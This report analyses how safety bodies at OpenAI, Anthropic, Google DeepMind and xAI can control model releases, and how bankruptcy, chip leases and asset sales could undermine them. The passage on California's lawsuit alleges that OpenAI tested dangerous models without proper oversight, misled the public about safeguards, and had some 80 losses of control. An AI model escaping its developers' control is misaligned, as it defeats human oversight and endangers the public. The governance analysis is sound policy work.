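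Not For Private Gain's second complaint is that the committee consists of part-time directors, with no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and had no chief executive by September. Apart from its subsidiaries, it had been a tiny organization, with gross receipts of $691,271 on its 2024 tax return, which names Altman as principal officer.

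The memorandum requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for its own engineers and access to unreleased models, and the board could overrule the PBC if it refused. But nine of the board's members are also directors of the PBC. Engineers on loan from the PBC might also hesitate to report on their usual managers.

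Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gave the coalition another reason to worry. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so this may not be his whole view of the Foundation's job. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said the committee governs safety practices "across all of OpenAI".

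OpenAI's replies to its critics have mostly concerned who has formal control. In a May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) accused an earlier petition of "serious misconceptions" and stressed that the nonprofit controlled the business and would continue to. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* repeated in October that the Foundation was in control. In its later complaints, the coalition agrees that the Foundation has kept the Class N stock and the power to choose directors, but asks whether anyone uses that control.

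The PBC's first annual report on its mission could answer some of this. The memorandum requires public reports "at least annually", so the first was probably due by late October 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain had found none by early September, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since. The coalition wants the report to include the wording of the committee's approval right, the resources OpenAI gives the committee, and what the committee heard about the incidents before July. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the contract would survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner.

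### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November 2026.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later. It does not name OpCo or OpenAI Global. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards, and then obstructed the state's investigation.

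An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither claim depends on the memorandum, so he can pursue the PBC directly even though it never became a party to the memorandum. Suing the Foundation may be harder. The complaint refers to both defendants together as "OpenAI", and its introduction does not separate what each one did. If the Foundation argues that it merely controls the PBC, the state may have to show that the Foundation itself misled people or contributed to the danger. Evidence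 of what the safety committee knew would then be important, and the state could demand it.

The fines could be small for a company of this size. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

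The orders Bonta seeks would probably matter more. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would give the PBC a duty that the Foundation could not waive, and the state could enforce it even if the safety committee did nothing. Such orders usually extend to a defendant's agents and to others who knowingly help it disobey, so OpCo could not safely ignore one just because the complaint does not name OpCo.

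## Do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have the same gap?

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, and several other companies separate that nonprofit from the company that appears to run much of the business. Anthropic has a much shorter chain. The same company sells shares to the public and signs contracts with customers, and a trust elects most of its directors. Google's arrangement is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's. Its research subsidiary, DeepMind, worried early about safety and spent years seeking independence from its parent, but failed. Since February 2026, xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose board he controls.

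### What Anthropic, PBC does itself

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, covers shares in Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. The shares sold for $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026).

Customers deal with the same company. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* define "Anthropic" as Anthropic, PBC. So Anthropic's board, like Larkmoor Models' board, is one step above the executives and engineers. If it votes to hold a model back, it doesn't have to persuade a second company's directors.

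The weights probably belong to Anthropic, PBC too. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust must get advance notice of certain acts, such as Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model or someone acquiring a majority of the shares. The rule on model transfers would make little sense if another company owned the models. If it covers transfers within the group, it might also give the trust a chance to object to a move like Bayer's transfer of its American stake to a subsidiary.

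Anthropic runs parts of its business through subsidiaries. Anthropic Ireland, Limited contracts with customers in the European Union and Britain. Another subsidiary leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and owes quarterly fees for it, according to contracts attached to the filing and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). That subsidiary somewhat resembles Larkmoor Compute. If Anthropic, PBC owns all of it, the parent's board can direct it fairly easily while the subsidiary is solvent.

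The filing also includes a list of subsidiaries as Exhibit 21.1. Securities rules require companies to name their subsidiaries and state where each is incorporated, but not to say what each one owns, and companies can leave out minor ones. The list could reveal an unexpected company, but it wouldn't show which company holds the weights.

A more important exception is that three companies outside the group, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through their own clouds. According to the documentation for its Bedrock service, Amazon copies a developer's model software into accounts that the developer cannot access. If Anthropic's board withdrew a model that Amazon was already running, Amazon's contract with Anthropic would determine how soon it had to stop, much as Microsoft's licence would in OpenAI's case.

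### From the trustees to the engineers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the trust this way so that trustees could weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders'.

The trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing. In terms of claims and powers, it has a great deal of power over Anthropic and no claim on its assets. If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would have to go through the board:

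1. The trustees learn of the danger. They advise management on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they may hear of it early.
2. They ask the directors they elected to act. The Class T share elects four of the seven directors, and the trust can remove any of those four who refuse.
3. The board votes. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they stay together.
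4. The board instructs Anthropic's executives, who instruct the engineers.

Anthropic's IPO filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from a few days before the filing, described the trust as able to block important decisions, but that seems to be true only indirectly, through the directors. OpenAI's committee is much further removed from the engineers, but OpenAI's agreement with California recognizes the committee's authority to halt a release, which the trust lacks.

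The third step is not automatic. The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary can do what the parent wants, as Anadarko's did, but Anthropic has many other shareholders. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors must weigh those shareholders' returns alongside its stated purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore money when they decide safety issues, but the cover of Anthropic's filing describes only the ordinary balancing duty. An Anthropic director could honestly decide that a six-month delay would cost too much for the safety it added, and the trust's remedy would be to elect someone else.

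The trust also needs to keep its seats filled. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow over time or as Anthropic raised money. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May. According to loops, the trust had not replaced Kreps as of 7 October, which left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

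So the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for only weeks. The trustees could presumably have filled the seat sooner, and there is no sign that a tied vote ever mattered. The charter has also changed since then. Still, the trustees were surprisingly unconcerned about losing the one-seat majority on which the trust's whole influence depends.

The trust has less direct influence over routine release decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore depend on managers for much of their information, as Larkmoor's safety board does.

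### The founders' majority

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. A company they own together, the Founder LLC, holds the only share of Class F stock. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The public can buy only Class A shares, whose holders, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

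Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the founders' share of the vote is much larger than their financial stake. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, for a combined 1.68 billion. A charitable fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion, so the founders own around a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

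If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Popular AI warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to choose the trust's directors, and the trust cannot use its four directors to win a shareholder vote. In principle, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board.

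The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. This could be useful for safety, because investors angry about a delayed model could sell their shares but could not replace the board or force a sale of the company. In the letter published with the prospectus, the founders say that Anthropic may move more slowly than it could in order to make its systems safer, even if competitors gain. Their example is a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

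That example is evidence about the founders, not about what the trust could do if they wanted to release something the trustees thought was dangerous.

### Who can change the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable argument for having some way to do this. The trustees answer to nobody outside the trust and pick their own successors, the arrangement was new, and a design mistake could otherwise have been permanent.

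But Anthropic didn't publish the trust agreement. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trustees. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Two years later loops was still asking for the agreement. The charter had no override, because turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. From this, loops reasoned that any override had to be in the trust agreement. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

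The October filing resolved much of the complaint about secrecy. Its exhibits include the trust and founder agreements, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Large parts of the commercial contracts are still blacked out, including the revenue targets that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to. Those targets could matter for safety, because a long pause might make Anthropic miss them.

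Publication has not removed the worry that the trust can be overruled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries a vote on only a few matters. They lose the stock if they leave for a competitor.

The trust is in a better position than its critics feared in 2024, because outside investors could not get rid of it on their own. But a serious dispute would most likely set the trustees against the founders, and the employees might then decide the outcome. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would apparently have a formal vote, and most of them hold shares that a long delay could make less valuable. But many people join Anthropic because of its concern for safety,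 so they might well side with the trustees.

Mowshowitz also says the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports this, since none of the four trustees in late October is mainly known for research on AI safety. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is mainly known for AI safety research, left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

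Trustees' independence can also be hard to maintain, because those who might later want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave up a seat on the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee.

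Vonk objects that Anthropic has deliberately switched off shareholder oversight, leaving governments as the main outside check. That is mostly right, but the listing made it much easier to sue over the directors' balancing duty. A stockholder now needs $2 million worth of shares instead of 2% of the company, which was worth $19.3 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. At the listing price, about 24,100 shares are enough. A shareholder worried about safety could afford that, and so could one who thought Anthropic was spending too much on it. Either would probably lose, because Delaware's courts give honest and informed directors so much freedom.

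Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, so the public can also read the trustees' own views. The company plans to publish such a report every year.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. TIME later reported that they had also got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

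They then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that one proposal would have made DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and is common among charities. Alphabet, which became Google's parent in 2015, would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology. The licence would have ruled out certain uses, such as weapons and surveillance. DeepMind's managers told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal.

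The proposal would have taken away Alphabet's power to choose DeepMind's directors. Alphabet would also have owed DeepMind a duty under the licence. This would have reversed the usual problem, in which a parent's promise doesn't bind its subsidiary. If Alphabet had used the technology in a weapon, DeepMind could have sued it as an independent company.

DeepMind might have been reluctant to refuse Alphabet a model, because it needed Alphabet's money. The British company's accounts show that its revenue has come from research for other Alphabet companies. A laboratory with legal autonomy and a single customer can refuse to hand over a model, but the customer can then stop paying for the next one. OpenAI was in a somewhat similar position with Microsoft in 2023.

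Without the deal, Google could reorganize DeepMind as it liked. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to TIME. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement of the change.

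Hassabis may have changed his mind. The announcement argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. But the 2014 promise, as reported, was reliable only if someone could enforce it. Its wording is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a contract term the founders could have taken to court or just an assurance.

Google DeepMind published the first version of Google's main safety policy for advanced models, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The version of February 2025 says that when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability, bodies such as these approve the response:

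- Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg
- Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs have been senior managers there
- Google's Trust and Compliance Council

These councils are made up of managers and employees who work close to the people building Gemini, Google's main family of models, so they should hear about a problem sooner than OpenAI's part-time directors or Anthropic's trustees. But they have no known power over Alphabet. If Alphabet's directors wanted to release a model that the councils had rejected, they could replace the managers or rewrite the framework. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so the other shareholders alone could not stop the directors.

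Moving Larkmoor's safety board into Models, as suggested earlier, would bring it nearer to the engineers but would have the same drawback, because Holdings could abolish the board.

A dispute in 2025 also raised the question of which company is answerable. Google had signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish a report on the model's safety testing until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by outside testers. Nobody involved seems to have cared which legal entity had signed. This would matter in court, though it hardly matters for political pressure.

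### xAI under SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, SpaceX's purchase would probably have made that status almost useless. As the only stockholder, SpaceX could have ignored a breach of the directors' duty or amended the charter under rules like Delaware's. The status is more useful in a company like Anthropic, PBC, which has outside shareholders who can sue.

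Musk controls SpaceX. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (May 2026), holders of its Class B shares elect a majority of the board. Musk elects those directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he has most of the combined votes. Because of his control, SpaceX planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under those rules.

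Anthropic and SpaceX each have a special class of stock that elects most of the board. Anthropic gave this stock to trustees who cannot profit from a release, while SpaceX's belongs to its chief executive, who is also chairman and would gain the most if the AI business succeeds.

Musk could probably stop a release of Grok, xAI's model, faster than anyone at the other three developers could stop one of theirs, because no director at SpaceX could outvote him for long. But the cover of the prospectus describes his control at length without mentioning a safety committee, and no SpaceX board body is known to have authority over model releases. In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework that relies on staff designated as "risk owners," who would be poorly placed to resist Musk.

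xAI therefore doesn't have OpenAI's gap, because it appears to have no independent body at all.

### The four developers compared

In this table, "undisclosed" means that no public document is known to identify the company concerned.

| Developer | Safety body | Its level | Its legal tool | Who holds the weights and deployment rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the nonprofit parent | Authority to halt a release; a contract with the PBC, whose text is undisclosed | Weights: undisclosed. Deployment: OpenAI's operating companies, and Microsoft under licence |
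| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Special shareholder of the main company | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Weights: probably Anthropic, PBC, but unconfirmed. Deployment: Anthropic, PBC, its Irish subsidiary and cloud partners |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Management of Google DeepMind and Google | Company policy, which Alphabet can change | Weights: undisclosed. Deployment: Google LLC and other Google companies |
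| xAI | No independent body known | None | xAI's own risk policy | Weights: undisclosed. Deployment: X.AI LLC under its 2025 terms; unclear since the SpaceX purchase |

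## What happens to safety controls when an AI company defaults or goes bankrupt?

The safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic get their power from choosing directors or from a parent company's authority over the business. Both powers weaken once a company cannot pay its debts, because lenders, landlords and a judge then gain some control over its property. An insolvent developer might well lose its compute before its weights, since it often doesn't own the chips.

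### Who owns the chips

In February 2026 the investment firm Valor Equity Partners used a new special purpose vehicle to buy $5.4 billion of AI chips and lease them to SpaceX, xAI's parent, for five years. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary from the asset manager that led the lending, lists $3.5 billion of first-lien debt, which has first claim on the vehicle's property, and $1.9 billion of equity. SpaceX guarantees the lease, so it would still be liable for unpaid rent if the chips had lost most of their value.

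Anthropic rents whole clusters of chips from SpaceX under agreements with SpaceX.AI LLC. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the agreements at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Meta, by contrast, put its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Bond investors supplied most of the roughly $27 billion cost. The venture owns the buildings and the power and cooling equipment, and Meta rents them for an initial four years. Meta also guarantees part of the site's value in case it leaves during the first 16 years.

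| Deal | Who owns the chips | Whose claim on the vehicle's or provider's property comes first | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valor's lease to SpaceX | The special purpose vehicle | The vehicle's first-lien lenders | The vehicle, or its lenders if they take over |
| SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic | SpaceX companies or the firms that lease chips to them | Lenders and lessors with rights over those chips | SpaceX.AI LLC, with or without a default |
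| Meta's Hyperion | Meta | The venture's bond investors, for the site only | The venture, as landlord |

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. So Anthropic could lose these chips in 2027 without missing a payment, and its trustees would have no vote on the decision.

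Anthropic also depends on SpaceX paying its own bills. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), the SpaceX subsidiary CTC Property had a balance of $13.3 billion at the end of June 2026 on hardware leased from Valor. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic uses any of that hardware. If it does, a default by CTC Property might let Valor reclaim chips that were running Claude. A careful customer would ask Valor to promise not to interrupt its use of the chips after such a default, but it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has that promise.

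Chip lenders often care more about the customer than about the company that borrowed. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares loans to the cloud company CoreWeave. One loan is secured by the equipment serving Meta, gives the lenders almost no claim on CoreWeave itself, and costs about 7% a year. Loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost 9% to 15%. A lender relying on Meta's payments has little reason to cut off a dangerous but profitable model, and seizing the chips would give it no right to the weights.

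### A lease or a loan?

SpaceX signed a much larger deal on 1 December 2026, under which a company managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. SpaceX pays 15% of each batch in advance and the rest over 19 quarters, at about 8.28% interest, and can then buy the equipment for a nominal sum. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes this as ownership in instalments.

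A bankruptcy judge might agree that SpaceX's lease is really a secured loan. American commercial law generally treats a lease as a secured loan if the customer cannot cancel it and can buy the equipment for a nominal price at the end. SpaceX can leave early only by paying the whole balance plus a further charge, so its lease is close to one that cannot be cancelled.

Whether a deal is a true lease or a loan affects how much leverage the chips' owner has. Suppose Larkmoor Compute is bankrupt and still owes $200 million on chips now worth $120 million. Under a true lease, Compute can keep the chips only by catching up on missed rent and then paying the rest in full. If the deal is really a loan, Compute can keep them by paying the lender $120 million over time, with interest. The other $80 million ranks alongside Compute's ordinary unsecured debts.

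A bankruptcy filing also triggers the automatic stay, a freeze that stops most creditors from collecting old debts, seizing property or ending contracts without the judge's permission. A cloud provider generally can't switch off a customer just because the customer filed or has unpaid bills from before the filing, although the customer must pay for what it uses afterward. But the stay protects only the company that filed. If Larkmoor Models went bankrupt and Compute did not, Compute's landlord could still cut off the chips that Models needed.

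### Who runs a bankrupt developer

A company that wants to reorganize, or to sell its business in working order, normally files under Chapter 11 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code. Its directors and managers stay in charge unless the judge finds a reason, such as fraud or gross mismanagement, to appoint a trustee. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over at once.

Holdings could usually keep electing Models' directors during Chapter 11. Courts have mostly interfered only when shareholders clearly abuse that power, a test from the 1980s bankruptcy of the asbestos company Johns-Manville. So the safety board could still reach the engineers through those directors.

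Models' directors would have less freedom, however, because they would need the judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business. They could probably add two weeks of tests before a launch without approval, but they would probably need it to withdraw the company's best-selling model for a year, and creditors could object at a hearing.

Whoever lends the company money during the bankruptcy may have more influence than the directors. The new loan usually has priority over most older debts, and the lender can insist on a detailed budget and a deadline for selling the business. A budget that left out the staff who test models or guard the weights would weaken safety without any vote to do so.

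### Selling the weights

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell property outside the ordinary course of business if a judge approves. The judge mainly asks whether the company has a sound business reason and ran an honest sale. Under section 363(f), the buyer can often take the property free of other people's interests in it, and those people have a claim on the sale proceeds instead.

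Courts read "interests" broadly. In 2003, the Third Circuit held that American Airlines had bought the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees.

A bankruptcy sale can undermine even a duty that Larkmoor Models owes in its own name, such as a contract to let a government laboratory test each new model. A buyer can purchase the model weights instead of the company's shares. The laboratory's contract would then be with a company that no longer held them, and its claim for damages would be hard to value because the laboratory had lost no money.

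The laboratory could respond by citing *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), in which a federal appeals court refused to let a bankruptcy trustee sell land free of a covenant that restricted it to homes. The neighbours wanted the restriction itself, and the court would not force them to take money instead. The laboratory could argue that it likewise wants the testing itself. But courts have long allowed restrictions on land to bind new owners, and they are much more reluctant to allow this for other kinds of property.

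The OpenAI Foundation's veto over sales of the PBC's material assets might not stop a sale in bankruptcy. Delaware law lets a company carry out a bankruptcy court's order without a further shareholder vote. The Bankruptcy Code requires a bankrupt nonprofit to follow state nonprofit law when it sells its property. That rule would protect the Foundation's own property, including its Class N shares, but not the PBC's, because the PBC is a for-profit business.

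Weights also differ from an airline because a company can sell the same file to several buyers. Creditors might make more from three buyers at $12 billion each than from one at $30 billion. They would agree with the safety board that the weights shouldn't be published, because publishing them would earn creditors nothing and destroy the price.

Ordinary bankruptcy usually leaves more time to object than a bank receivership like Washington Mutual's, but a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' North American business to Barclays within a week of Lehman's filing. An AI developer losing researchers daily could make a similar case for a fast sale. A safety board that missed the hearing would have little recourse, because an appeal can rarely undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer.

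### Licensees who already have a copy

A bankrupt company can keep the contracts it finds useful and reject the rest, and rejecting a contract counts as breaching it. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a company use this power to end a licensee's right to use a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a licensee keep using the technology for the rest of the licence if it continues to pay royalties.

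The section covers patents, copyrights and trade secrets. It doesn't mention model weights, but a secret file of great commercial value fits the usual idea of a trade secret. Microsoft could therefore probably keep using the OpenAI models it already had, even if OpenAI rejected Microsoft's licence. A customer that could use the models only through OpenAI's servers would be worse off, because the section doesn't force a bankrupt company to keep its servers running.

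The effect of bankruptcy on a safety term depends on who has to perform it. The licensee keeps its rights as they stood before the bankruptcy, so if the licence never allowed it to remove a model's safeguards, bankruptcy should not allow it to either. But the developer no longer has to provide updates or support. If it had promised to supply a fix within a day of finding a dangerous flaw, it could stop supplying fixes, and the licensee would be running an old model that nobody was obliged to repair.

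### Regulators can still act

The automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. California could continue its suit against OpenAI if OpenAI filed for bankruptcy. A court could order changes to how the company tests models and set the amount of any fine, but the state would have to wait with other creditors to collect it.

A bankrupt company must also obey state law while it runs its business. The Supreme Court applied a related principle in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), where the trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company wanted to abandon contaminated sites that would cost more to clean up than they were worth. The Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

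By analogy, a trustee could not stop guarding a dangerous model to save money if a law required someone to guard it. The company's own safety policy would not be enough to prevent the trustee from doing so.

### Does a public promise travel with the asset?

The online toy shop Toysmart told its customers it would never share their personal information. It closed in May 2000 and tried to sell its customer list. The Federal Trade Commission sued, arguing that the sale would make the promise deceptive. The two sides agreed that Toysmart could sell the list only with the rest of its website, to a buyer in a related business that would honour the privacy policy. Dozens of states objected that even this allowed too much, and the bankruptcy judge wouldn't approve the restriction before a buyer had appeared.

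Toysmart's majority owner was Disney. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

In 2005, Congress restricted the sale of personal information in bankruptcy. If a company's privacy policy forbids handing over this information, the sale must either follow the policy or go through a special review. An independent ombudsman can advise the judge, who must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that no one has shown it would break other laws.

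The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won the bidding with $305 million, after the drug company Regeneron had bid $256 million. The nonprofit agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data, and set up a privacy advisory board. The judge approved the sale in June, over the remaining states' objections.

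The parties also arranged for 23andMe to put the data into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares. This helped them argue that they weren't handing the data to an outsider. Corporate separateness often lets a buyer avoid a seller's obligations, and in this case it helped the sale get past a consent requirement.

Safety promises have no equivalent of the 2005 amendment. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't require a judge to consider whether selling a model is consistent with the seller's safety policy, or provide an ombudsman to represent people the model might harm. The FTC could argue, as it did in Toysmart, that a developer deceived its customers by promising never to release an unapproved model and then selling the model to someone who would. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a promise about other people's safety than for one about customers'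 own names and addresses.

Although a statute applied, the 23andMe bankruptcy doesn't show what a judge would do if protecting privacy meant accepting a lower bid. The winning bidder offered more than Regeneron, and both had promised to follow the privacy policies.

### A choice between two bids

Suppose Larkmoor Models has grown enormously, gone bankrupt and attracted two bids. One company offers $30 billion with no safety conditions. Another offers $24 billion and agrees that the safety board must approve every release. Models owes $28 billion. Leaving out legal costs and interest:

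| Who receives the money | $30 billion bid | $24 billion bid | Loss from choosing the safer bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' creditors | $28 billion (100%) | $24 billion (85.7%) | $4 billion |
| Holdings, as shareholder | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

The public may lose if the first bid wins, but it has no claim in the bankruptcy and doesn't appear in the table. Holdings' safety board wants the second bid, but its bondholders want the $2 billion.

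Interest would shift more of the loss to the creditors. A year's interest on $28 billion at 7% is $1.96 billion. If the judge followed the Hertz decision and made a solvent company pay that interest, the first bid would leave Holdings with $40 million, and the creditors would bear nearly all of the $6 billion difference.

Bankruptcy judges approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so they can choose a lower bid that is more likely to close or that leaves fewer unpaid claims. Danger to the public would count most clearly if it created a legal or financial risk for the sale. Someone would have to show, for example, that the highest bidder's plans were illegal or that a regulator was likely to block the purchase.

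That risk can be worth a lot. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a regulator blocks the first buyer, after which the business would fetch only $18 billion. In billions, the creditors can then expect:

**28 × (1 − p) + 18 × p = 28 − 10p**

This falls below the safer bid's $24 billion once *p* exceeds 40%. The total expected price, 30 − 12*p*, falls below $24 billion only when *p* exceeds 50%. When *p* is between 40% and 50%, the creditors would want the safer bid even though the other bid had the higher expected price. A regulator with a believable threat could therefore change the result without the judge putting any value on safety.

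A public benefit corporation's directors might argue that their duty to balance interests lets them recommend the lower bid. That argument appears to be untested in bankruptcy. Creditors who stood to lose $4 billion would surely reply that the directors must now get the highest price for the company's property.

The safer bid is much easier to choose if the company sells earlier. If Models owed only $20 billion, both bids would pay its creditors in full. Holdings would receive $10 billion from the higher bid or $4 billion from the safer one, and it could give up the $6 billion difference for its mission without taking anything from Models' creditors.

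Otherwise, a government or foundation could pay the difference. Adding $4 billion to the second bid would leave the creditors no worse off before interest, much as Disney's payment settled the Toysmart dispute. A parent with enough cash could also buy the weights and keep them out of use. This is conceivable, since Washington Mutual's parent eventually had $7.5 billion to distribute after losing its bank, but a parent whose only valuable asset was its shares in the developer would have nothing to bid with.

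### Can a special share block a bankruptcy?

A safety body might prefer to prevent a bankruptcy filing altogether. State law and the company's charter determine who can authorize one, and some charters require the consent of an independent director or the holder of a "golden share". Courts are suspicious of these arrangements because a company can't sign away its right to file.

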